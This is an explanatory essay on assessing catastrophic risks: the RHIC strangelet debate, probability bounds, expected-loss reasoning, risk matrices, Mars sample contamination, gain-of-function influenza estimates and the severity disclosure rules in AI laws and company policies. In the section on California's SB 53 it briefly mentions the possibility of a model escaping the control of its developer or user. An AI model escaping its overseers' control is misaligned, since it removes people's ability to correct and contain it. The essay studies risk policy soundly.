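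### Could a physics experiment destroy the Earth?

In 1999 a dispute about a particle collider raised the question of what a probability means when the possible harm is as large as it could be. Brookhaven, a laboratory on Long Island, was about to start up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote to *Scientific American* to reassure them, but he mentioned another speculative danger, the *strangelet*. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), his letter seems to have started a new fear.

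A strangelet is a hypothetical clump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two lighter kinds found in ordinary nuclei. If a strangelet were stable and had a negative charge, it would attract a nucleus, absorb it and grow. It might eventually convert the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they finished by the end of September 1999 and concluded that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe.

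Physicists also looked for evidence that didn't depend on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other and with the Moon for billions of years. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, some of the effects should be visible.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) used the rate of supernovae to limit the risk from RHIC. Dangerous strangelets made by collisions in space would drift into the gas that forms new stars and eventually make those stars explode like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance that one gold collision makes a dangerous strangelet must be below about 1 in 10^19. RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year, so the chance of it making a dangerous strangelet would be below about 2 in a billion a year, or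 1 in 50 million over its planned ten years. Dar and his colleagues called this a "safe and stringent upper bound".

The Brookhaven panel used the Moon's survival to bound the probability of a catastrophe at RHIC. Its revised report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, gives several bounds because the result depends on which natural collisions count as similar to those in the collider. Low-energy collisions between iron nuclei are common on the Moon and give a very tight bound. Collisions at RHIC's energy involving nuclei as heavy as gold are so rare on the Moon that they give no bound.

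In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the main bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The last column extends his calculation to all the bounds.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Supernovae, Earth destroyed quickly | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, Earth destroyed slowly | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
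| Moon, iron on iron at low energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, heavy nuclei on iron at low energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron on iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, heavy nuclei on iron at RHIC's energy | 1 (no bound) | 6 billion |

Kent's best-known figures, 120 and 60,000, are both multiplied correctly. The published version of his paper gave twice the correct probability for the second, an error he corrected in 2015. He calls the 60,000 bound the panel's most conservative, but this is true only if one leaves out the last row.

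These numbers are upper bounds, not forecasts. Kent stresses that a bound is compatible with a true risk of zero, as current theory implies. He proposes asking whether people would go ahead if they knew that the risk was *equal* to the bound. If not, the bound alone isn't reassuring enough. He thought it clear that the US government would never have approved RHIC if the collider had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. He argues that a 1 in 50 million risk of killing everyone is at least as bad, provided that 6 billion deaths are at least 6 billion times as bad as one.

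Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Yet considering the probability alone had misled some very able people. According to Kent, the Brookhaven panel's first report described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and his colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But a bound of 2 in a billion a year adds up to 1 over that time, so it would not rule out even certain destruction.

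### The reply from theory

After Kent's criticism, the panel refined its lunar bounds by a factor of ten and removed its claims that the bounds were comfortable. In the revised report, the panel states that it did not try to decide what probability would be acceptable, or to weigh the probability against "the severity of its consequences". The report therefore explicitly assesses only probability, even though the potential harm was obvious.

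The panel's main reply was that its case did not depend on the Moon. A catastrophe would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, very small strangelets to last long enough to do damage, their stable form to have a negative charge, and the collider to be able to make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely and knew of no plausible way for the collider to make such strangelets. In one model, which they considered very generous, the chance that RHIC would ever make a typical dangerous strangelet was about 2 in 10^35. Multiplying that by 6 billion people gives an expected loss far below a trillionth of a death. They also pointed out that any bound fails under bad enough assumptions about physics.

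This is a strong reply, and Kent didn't try to refute it. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he had already described ways the cosmic-ray bounds could fail, and had noted that these flaws didn't affect the theoretical arguments. In his 2003 paper, he considers only whether the bounds would be enough by themselves. But Dar and colleagues can't make this reply, because they had put theoretical arguments aside and wrote that theorists couldn't settle whether RHIC would make strangelets. Kent also objected that the first report's mistaken remarks about risk had helped to win government approval and reassure the public, and that Brookhaven, as far as he knew, had never sought approval again on the basis of the revised version.

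RHIC began running in 2000. A later search led by Jack Sandweiss, another member of the panel, found no sign of a strangelet, as *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports.

### If the safety argument is wrong

A probability of 2 in 10^35 is correct only if the physics behind it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, A that the safety argument is sound and ¬A that it is flawed. Then

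P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given ¬A) × P(¬A)

A report gives only P(X given A), the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. An extra 1 in a million hardly matters when the reported probability is 10%.

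Serious flaws in scientific papers are much more common than 1 in a billion. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Specialists can make serious mistakes even when they have strong reasons to be careful. The designers of a 1954 hydrogen bomb test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium.

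The supernova argument has about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom identified a flaw in the reasoning from survival. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After correcting for this, they still got an upper bound on the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, but RHIC had already been running for five years.

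Ord and his colleagues then turned to the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from it, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without further argument.

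The result depends mostly on that last number, which nobody knows how to estimate. Most mistakes in a safety argument don't make its conclusion false. For example, a unit error in calculating a strangelet's charge doesn't make strangelets likely to destroy the Earth. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust a reported probability of 1 in 10^35, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. *Probing the Improbable* recommends independent arguments, each of which covers the case in which the others fail. For example, the physicists Giddings and Mangano (2008) argued that any black holes produced at the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that dense stars would already have been destroyed if neutral, stable black holes could grow quickly.

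The formula also strengthens the case for showing probability and harm separately. In the collider dispute, the probability of a catastrophe was extremely uncertain, but there was little doubt about how many people one would kill. A single figure, such as an expected loss of 120 deaths, doesn't show which of these estimates a critic should question.

### Whether to count people who would never be born

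Kent could give a firm figure of 6 billion deaths only because he had so far counted just the people already alive. Destroying the Earth would also prevent later generations from existing. Physicists cannot settle by measurement whether that is part of the harm, because it is a question of values.

Kent made a rough estimate of the effect of including future generations. The Earth will remain habitable for perhaps a billion years. If 10 billion people were alive at any one time and each lived for 100 years, there would be 10 million successive populations, or 10^17 lives. At the supernova bound of 1 in 50 million, the expected loss rises from 120 lives to 2 billion, although the probability hasn't changed.

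The limit on acceptable risk also depends on how many deaths are counted. British guidelines for radioactive waste aimed to keep the risk of an event that might kill about five people below 1 in a million a year. Scaling this to 6 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year for a disaster that kills everyone. Counting future generations lowers it to about 1 in 10^22.

Kent would count future lives fully, partly because he sees no good reason to prefer an unknown person alive today to an unknown person in the future. He also cites the waste guidelines, which give people in the future at least as much protection as people today. The guidelines support him less than they seem to, because they protect people who will exist, and one can accept them while denying that never being born harms anyone. Kent admits that it is hard to say who would bear the loss. He suggests asking whether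 it would be far worse to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone and leave the planet habitable. People who answer yes give great weight to future lives, because the two death tolls are nearly the same.

An assessor can report the deaths of living people on one line and the loss of future lives on another, with the assumptions about population and survival beside it. This leaves open how much future lives should count. An assessor who reports only an expected loss has to decide that, and readers may not realise that the figure depends on the decision.

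### Tiny chances of vast harm

Once a loss can reach 10^17 lives, almost any probability seems to matter. A 1 in 10^15 chance of losing them all has the same expected loss as the certain death of 100 people. In an extreme version of this problem, which philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens enormous harm if you refuse. However unlikely you think the threat is, the stranger can name a harm large enough to make the expected loss exceed the value of the wallet. Weitzman's infinite expected losses raise a similar difficulty.

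Critics of Ord and colleagues object that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't somehow destroy the world, so perhaps nobody should ever drop one. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two expected losses cancel out. This answer works for pencils but less well for colliders, because physicists had described step by step how a strangelet would consume the Earth, and nobody had described a comparable way in which leaving the machine switched off would do so.

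Kent points out that basic research might also lead to a discovery that saves or enables a vast number of lives, and that the probability of this needn't be small compared with 1 in 10^15. An analyst could weigh this possible benefit against the risk, although both estimates would be little more than guesses. Kent doubts that strict limits would bring life to a halt, and thinks regulators should wait for specific examples before abandoning the limits.

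Some physicists and administrators preferred a cut-off called the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from a large asteroid. Kent puts that natural risk at about 1 in a billion a year. He finds the test unconvincing because an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. Small risks also add up across experiments. A thousand experiments just under the limit would together carry a risk of nearly 1 in a million, or about 6,000 expected deaths among 6 billion people.

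The objection has less force where the probabilities aren't tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that a contractor's engineers gave NASA before the *Challenger* disaster. It dismisses Pascal's mugging on the ground that the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are "very far from tiny".

Even when the probabilities are tiny, the objection is about how to act on probability multiplied by harm, not about what to put in a report. A reader who thinks people should ignore a 1 in 10^15 chance must be able to recognise one. If a report gives only an expected loss of 100 lives, that reader can't distinguish an extremely unlikely extinction from an accident that is certain to kill 100 people.

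## What can be reported when the consequences cannot be estimated?

In the collider dispute, everyone knew how many people would die if a strangelet consumed the Earth, and the physicists argued about how probable that was. For some other dangers, the probability is easier to estimate than the consequences. An engineer can test how often a container leaks without knowing what its contents would do outside. People who assess such dangers often object to any rule that would require them to quantify the harm.

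### The case against requiring a number

The simplest objection to quantifying consequences is that there are no data on them. Tests on seals and valves can show how often a container leaks. But if nobody has ever seen the substance inside do harm, an analyst has no past losses to fit a curve to and no mechanism to simulate.

A number can also look more exact than the knowledge behind it. A prediction of 14,300 deaths seems carefully calculated even if one input was a guess that could be wrong by a factor of 100. People may then quote the figure without mentioning the guess. Reporting that the death toll is unknown might mislead fewer readers.

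In *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA*, Aagaard (2012) argues against bringing back the rule that made US agencies analyse the worst case. The worst case is often unclear, because some scenarios must be too unlikely to examine. Uncertainty is also so common in environmental planning that one rule can't suit every case. And agencies tend to play down unlikely disasters while a project's opponents concentrate on them, so the two sides would argue over which scenario is the worst instead of planning for a range of outcomes. He wants agencies to explain instead how the probability, severity and uncertainty of a risk affect their decision.

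Details of a catastrophe could also help somebody cause one. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended against publishing two papers on modified bird flu viruses after a scientist presented one of the experiments in 2011. A risk assessor might have the same worry about describing what an attack could do.

### Ranges and upper bounds

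False precision is the easiest of these problems to avoid, because an assessor can give a range instead of an exact figure. If the evidence supports only "between 10,000 and 10 million deaths", the assessor can write that.

A wide range of possible death tolls can be enough for a decision. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year. A safety system that costs $1 million a year would halve that chance, and the regulator is willing to spend up to $10 million to save a life. If a disaster would kill *D* people, the system saves an average of 0.00005 × *D* lives a year, so it is worth buying if *D* is above 2,000. If the estimated range is 10,000 to 10 million deaths, the system is worth buying at every figure in it. If the range were 100 to 10,000 instead, a better estimate might change the decision.

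Sometimes an assessor can defend only an upper bound on the consequences. A bounding analysis works if the risk is acceptable even at that pessimistic figure, as it was for the NRC in 2026. It is less useful when the only defensible bound is the population of the world, because the risk is then acceptable only if the probability is extremely low, and a probability that low is hard to trust.

### Asking experts

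Without a record of accidents, an analyst can use *structured expert elicitation*, a formal way of collecting specialists' judgements. The analyst first defines the quantity precisely, for example as deaths within a year of a release. Each expert then gives a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. The experts answer separately so that nobody just follows the most senior person. In some versions, the analyst also asks test questions with known answers. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the right answer only 40% of the time is overconfident, and the analyst can give that expert less weight.

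This makes the guesswork visible and shows how far the experts disagree, but it relies on the experts knowing something relevant. Doctors who have treated many infectious diseases can probably say something useful about a new strain of influenza. They would have much less to go on with an organism from another planet, even if they scored well on test questions about known diseases. When nobody has relevant experience, the objection that numbers make guesses look authoritative still holds, and reporting an average of ten guesses is probably worse than admitting ignorance.

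### Choosing a worst case

The British government publishes a National Risk Register, a list of emergencies the country might face. For each one, officials describe a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, a bad but plausible version of the emergency that leaves out the most unlikely variations. Hospitals and fire services can then prepare for a specific situation.

Limiting the scenario to a "reasonable" worst case partly addresses Aagaard's complaint that nobody can identify the worst case, but somebody still has to decide how severe a scenario can be and still count as plausible. With a heavy tail, much of the expected harm may lie beyond that point, so the scenario is useful for emergency planning but not for calculating an expected loss. Describing several scenarios of different sizes, as points on an exceedance curve, would avoid this problem and give the two sides less reason to argue over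 a single scenario.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations sort their risks with a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for acceptable risks, yellow for those to watch and red for those that need action. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that national and international standards have encouraged the use of risk matrices, although little research has tested whether the matrices improve decisions.

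Suppose a risk matrix has two bands for probability and two for deaths. A probability above 0.001 a year is "high", a death toll above 100 is "high", and the cell where both are high is red.

| Risk | Probability per year | Deaths | Likelihood | Severity | Colour | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0009 | 9,000 | Low | High | Yellow | 8.1 |
| B | 0.002 | 110 | High | High | Red | 0.22 |

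The matrix ranks B above A, but A's expected loss is about 37 times as large. Moving the boundaries would fix this pair but misrank another, because very different numbers in the same band get the same rating.

Cox's criticism of risk matrices follows from the modest requirement that every risk in a red cell should have a larger expected loss than every risk in a green one. The lowest band of likelihood normally begins at zero, so each cell in it includes risks so improbable that their expected loss is almost nothing, however many people they would kill. Some risks in green cells have larger expected losses, so no cell in the lowest band can be red. If an assessor puts human extinction in that band, a matrix that meets Cox's requirement can never give it the highest priority.

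Many risk matrices in use don't meet even modest requirements. The petroleum industry magazine JPT describes a review of published papers in which most of the matrices had inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a matrix from a US military standard that misranks fuel-leak hazards. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that matrices do worst when probability falls as severity rises, and that ranking the risks at random would then work better. Risks that range from common minor accidents to rare catastrophes fit that pattern.

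A severity band with numerical limits, such as "between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths", is still a usable range, but an open-ended band, such as "more than 1,000 deaths", has the same weakness as a single threshold. An assessor can avoid most of the problems a matrix causes by printing the underlying estimates next to the colours.

### Keeping dangerous details secret

An attacker would mainly want to know how to cause a catastrophe, such as which changes make a virus more contagious or where a dam is weakest. A death toll rarely reveals this. But terrorists could use a list of chemical plants ranked by the number of people within reach of a gas cloud to choose a target. In that case, the assessor could publish a national range and give the figures for each plant to the regulator in confidence.

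Secrecy is a good reason to withhold some results from the public, but not a reason to skip estimating the harm. An assessor who cites secrecy should be able to show the estimate to someone authorized to see it.

### Samples from Mars

Planners for missions that would bring rocks back from Mars have the best case for limiting only a probability. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harming the Earth's environment with matter from space. Since the late 1990s, the guideline has required the chance of a single unsterilised particle above a certain size escaping into that environment to be below 1 in a million.

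The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), a study for the European Space Agency, compares this limit with Kaplan and Garrick's triplet and finds that it contains only two of the three parts, a scenario and a probability. The study group did not try to add the third, the consequences. To estimate them, it would have needed to know whether Mars has life, whether the sample would contain any, and whether that life could survive, multiply and spread on Earth and cause harm. Engineers can use the spacecraft's design to calculate the chance of a leak, but nobody can quantify the later steps.

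The group considered modelling an outbreak, but an epidemic model needs inputs such as the incubation period, the route of transmission and the fatality rate, and they had none of these for a Martian organism. As worst-case stand-ins, they cited simulations of known germs escaping from a laboratory in Boston. Of the simulations that began with one unnoticed infection with the 1918 influenza virus, 28% led to at least 100 infections among the public, but only 0.02% led to at least 100 deaths.

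This is an odd choice for a worst case, since the real 1918 virus killed tens of millions of people. The simulations covered one modern city and assumed that vaccines, drugs and isolation would help. The group stressed that it had no reason to expect such germs in the sample. Its other examples show that an escape can do enormous harm without infecting people. Potato blight led to 1.5 million deaths from starvation in Ireland. After someone released a rabbit virus on a single French estate in 1952, 90% of the wild rabbits died within two years.

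The limit of 1 in a million has no better foundation. The European Science Foundation traces the figure to a 1973 notice in the US government's official journal. The Food and Drug Administration then adopted it as a lifetime risk that was "essentially zero", apparently without consulting many experts. Regulators have since applied it to one person's lifetime risk of cancer, one person's annual risk of death, and the chance that a sterilised surgical instrument still carries a live microbe. None of these risks resembles a threat to all life on Earth. If a leak were certain to kill 8 billion people, a 1 in a million chance of a leak would mean 8,000 expected deaths.

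The group answers that the limit is a "reduction factor" rather than a level of acceptable risk. Keeping the chance of escape below 1 in a million makes the danger at least a million times smaller than it would be if the particles were certain to escape. This is correct, and it doesn't require an estimate of the harm. But no calculation could show that a factor of a million is enough without some idea of the harm.

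The group therefore added precautions that don't depend on the number. It said that designers should use the best containment available at a reasonable cost, and that laboratories should treat the sample like the most dangerous class of known germs until they learn more. It also lowered the size of the smallest particle that must be contained, from 0.2 to 0.01 micrometres, with some flexibility up to 0.05, because it could no longer rule out harm from something as small as a virus. So the planners took the possible consequences into account without estimating them.

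Omitting an estimate of the consequences is easier to defend when the assessors have a plan for finding out what they could be. The *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026), a review for the European Space Agency, keeps the limit but calls it "a practical convention" and notes that recent pandemics may have changed what risks the public will accept. If a mission confirmed signs of life on Mars before the samples left, the agencies would have to reconsider the whole framework immediately. *Mars sample return campaign* (USGS, 2026) describes a proposed three-step test for biological hazards in the samples and a statistical method for deciding when the samples may leave the laboratory.

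### Enhanced influenza viruses

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more contagious or more harmful in mammals. Two months later, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and estimated the risk from accidents in the influenza work.

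Lipsitch and Inglesby started with 4 accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. They put the chance that one such infection would spread around the world at 5% to 60%. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does the work. Past influenza pandemics have infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and the two researchers assumed that 1% to 60% of those infected would die. They estimated that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and that the expected loss was between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

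The figure of 2 million is a mistake. Taking 24% of 7 billion people and then 1% of those gives about 17 million. That fits the published expected loss, because 0.01% of 17 million is about 1,700, while 0.01% of 2 million is 200. A later ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*, quotes a summary that repeats both figures. Critics of quantification worry about this kind of wrong number, which people keep quoting. But readers can find the mistake with simple arithmetic because Lipsitch and Inglesby published their inputs, and they could not check the word "catastrophic" in the same way.

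The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory did such experiments, replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started with the same infection records but reached a very different result for his own laboratory.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | less than 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
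| Infection that spreads | 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year | less than once in 33 billion years |
| Deaths in a pandemic | about 17 million (printed as 2 million) to 1.4 billion | no figure |

Fouchier assumed that his laboratory's extra precautions made infections at least 10 times rarer, that a vaccinated and treated worker would shed 100 times less virus, and that quarantine would cut the spread by another factor of 100. Without these three assumptions, his estimate of 33 billion years would fall to 330,000 years.

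Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of 10 arbitrary. They thought vaccines and drugs would reduce infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8 at best, and objected that Fouchier had no data for the effect of quarantine. Fouchier had also pointed out that none of the four infections involved a virus, but they replied that the absence of viral infections is weak evidence in a record this short. By a standard statistical rule, no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15% a year, which is close to the figure Fouchier was trying to replace.

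Fouchier also called the death toll unrealistic, because viruses adapted to laboratory animals might spread less easily among people and kill fewer of them. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that he didn't offer a fatality rate of his own. He didn't really need one for his conclusion, because at his estimate of less than once in 33 billion years, even a pandemic that killed all 7 billion people would mean an expected loss of at most about 0.2 deaths a year. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest probability, a pandemic that killed only 170,000 people, a hundredth of their minimum death toll, would still mean an expected loss of 17 deaths per laboratory-year.

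Most of the disagreement was therefore about probability. The two sides' probability estimates differ by a factor of more than 30 million, while the estimated death tolls span a factor of about 80. Better records of laboratory infections would have done more to settle the dispute than a better fatality rate, but one can see this only by comparing the ranges for probability and deaths. Fouchier's probability estimate is also so small that, as with the collider, the chance of a flaw in his argument matters far more than the estimate itself.

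The US National Institutes of Health then paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for an independent study, under a contract worth $1.1 million according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Casagrande (2015), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, planned to model both the probability and the consequences of accidents. Summarizing the results, Casagrande (2016) described the assessment as comparative. His team measured how much the risk changed when researchers worked with modified viruses instead of natural ones, and assessed deliberate misuse only semi-quantitatively. Estimating such a ratio takes less data than estimating an absolute figure, but the ratio doesn't give the expected number of deaths.

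Other researchers took absolute figures from the study anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites it for a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic, and for 4 million to 80 million deaths from a laboratory outbreak of natural influenza. The probability covers the whole country, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby's covers a single laboratory, so the study implies a lower risk than theirs if more than a few laboratories do the work.

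The numbers made the dispute more specific but didn't end it. Lipsitch and Inglesby had complained that long qualitative arguments on both sides had resolved nothing. After they published, the two sides argued about how often workers become infected and how well quarantine works, questions that researchers can investigate. Lipsitch and Inglesby's numbers can't have caused the funding pause, which came first, but the commissioned study informed NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain of Function Research* (2016), which advised the government on how to evaluate proposed experiments.

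### Unknown, uncertain or unstudied

A consequence is *unknown* if nobody can describe the steps from the event to the harm well enough to put a useful bound on the size of the harm. The harm from a Martian organism is unknown in this sense. An assessor can still report which steps are missing, why known cases are poor substitutes, and what discovery would make an estimate possible. A limit on probability is a reasonable standard in such cases, as long as nobody presents it as a measure of the whole risk.

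A consequence is *uncertain but can be bounded* if people understand the mechanism but not the exact inputs. An influenza pandemic could kill 17 million people or a billion, depending mostly on the fatality rate. The assessor can report that range and name the input that accounts for most of the spread. Fouchier could have published a lower range based on the fatality rate he thought was correct.

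A consequence is *unstudied* if suitable methods and data exist but nobody has used them. The consequences of pool fires were unstudied, at least as far as the NRC's assessment went, when the agency lost in court in 2012. Nuclear engineers had been modelling the effects of radioactive releases since the 1970s, and the NRC's own staff later did so for the pools at one site.

When an assessment gives no figure for a consequence, readers can easily mistake one that nobody has studied for one that is unknown. To tell which it is, a reader can ask what input is missing and what the assessor did to find it. The Mars group could name the incubation period, route of transmission and fatality rate as missing inputs, and explain why nobody would learn them before the samples arrived. An assessor who can't give a similar answer probably hasn't tried to make the estimate.

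## What do AI laws and company policies require a risk assessment to state?

Laws and company policies on catastrophic AI risk usually describe how bad a disaster must be before the rules cover it. Some give a number of deaths or a sum of money. Usually this number only sets the scope of the rules, without requiring the company to estimate how much harm its models could do.

A *scope threshold* is the smallest harm a document covers. A *severity estimate* is an estimate of how much harm a particular disaster would do. Suppose a law covers any AI-assisted attack that would kill more than 50 people. A company finds that its model could help someone release gas in a railway station and kill about 80 people, or start an epidemic and kill 80 million. The company can show that the law covers both attacks just by showing that each would kill more than 50 people, but if it stopped there, its report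 would describe the two in the same way.

The table gives the scope thresholds in two state laws and in the policies of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models). Anthropic's policy is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Document | Harm it covers |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
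| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The same |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | "The most severe potential harms", with no figure |

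An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would pass California's threshold but not OpenAI's, unless it also did enormous economic damage.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, almost exactly as the ISO/IEC safety guide does. The Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers that such models create. A Code of Practice that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 sets out the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act.

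The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the Code that deals with catastrophes, commits companies that sign it to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. No other text in this section requires both so plainly. A report that gave only probabilities would not satisfy it. However, companies may give their estimates in numbers or words. The chapter's examples include a single verbal score such as "moderate", a matrix that combines an unlikely event with a high impact, and a matrix of percentage and euro ranges.

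A company that reported only "moderate" would be using a permitted format, but its readers couldn't tell a likely small harm from an unlikely enormous one. The company would still have had to estimate probability and severity to get the score, and a regulator could ask to see both estimates.

Signatories also accept that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Verbal estimates could therefore become harder to defend over time. If researchers develop a credible way to calculate deaths from an AI-assisted epidemic, a company that still wrote only "high impact" would have trouble claiming that its method was state of the art.

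The Code separates the decision to accept a risk from the estimate of that risk. A company normally defines tiers by what a model can do, such as guiding a beginner through the production of a known pathogen. Including risk estimates in the tiers is optional. A company could estimate that an epidemic would kill millions and then accept the risk solely because its model was below the relevant tier. Like the NRC's surrogate frequencies for nuclear plants, these tiers are defensible if someone has worked out how much harm a model just below the tier could do.

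The public may not see much of this work. The Code requires signatories to adopt a safety framework containing a "high-level description" of how they assess and reduce risk, as quoted in a template for such frameworks by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A company sends its assessment of a particular model to the EU's AI Office, and has to publish a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

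### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. The law doesn't specify whether the results must include a probability, a death toll or any other number.

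The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition sets a numerical threshold for the harm but not for its likelihood.

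To assess catastrophic risk in this sense, a company has to judge whether there is a material chance of harm above the threshold. This judgment expresses the probability of exceeding the threshold in words, and it gives little information about the expected harm when the largest losses account for most of it. A company that found a material chance of more than 50 deaths, and published only that, could argue that it had complied even if the plausible death toll ran into the millions.

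SB 53 also requires a company to describe how it incorporates international standards into its framework. One such standard, the ISO/IEC guide, counts severity as part of risk. But a duty to describe how a company uses standards in general is a weak basis for requiring it to adopt one standard's definition, especially when the law has its own.

The American rulings on nuclear waste don't fill the gap either, because they concern federal agencies, while SB 53 is a disclosure law for private companies. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under it.

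SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may more effectively push companies to disclose severity. Suppose a company calls a risk "low" because a disaster is improbable, while its own staff think it could kill hundreds of millions. Readers who take "risk" to include severity would get the wrong impression. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the company could point out that many experts use "risk" to mean probability. The company would be safer writing that the *probability* is low.

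New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law, including its lower threshold. It would cover an attack with 80 casualties, but the lower threshold doesn't require a company to estimate how many casualties an attack would cause.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

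Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical", for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. These levels describe what a model can do, not how much risk it poses. A model with "High" capability in biology could still be unlikely to cause an epidemic if OpenAI has safeguards that stop people from misusing it.

When a model reaches one of these levels, OpenAI's staff judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework already defines severe harm, so they mostly have to consider how likely it is. They don't have to estimate whether a disaster would kill 5,000 people or 500 million, though ideally the number would affect which safeguards they consider sufficient.

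Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework uses language closer to that of risk analysis. Its "critical capability levels" are the points at which a model could become seriously dangerous without further precautions. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

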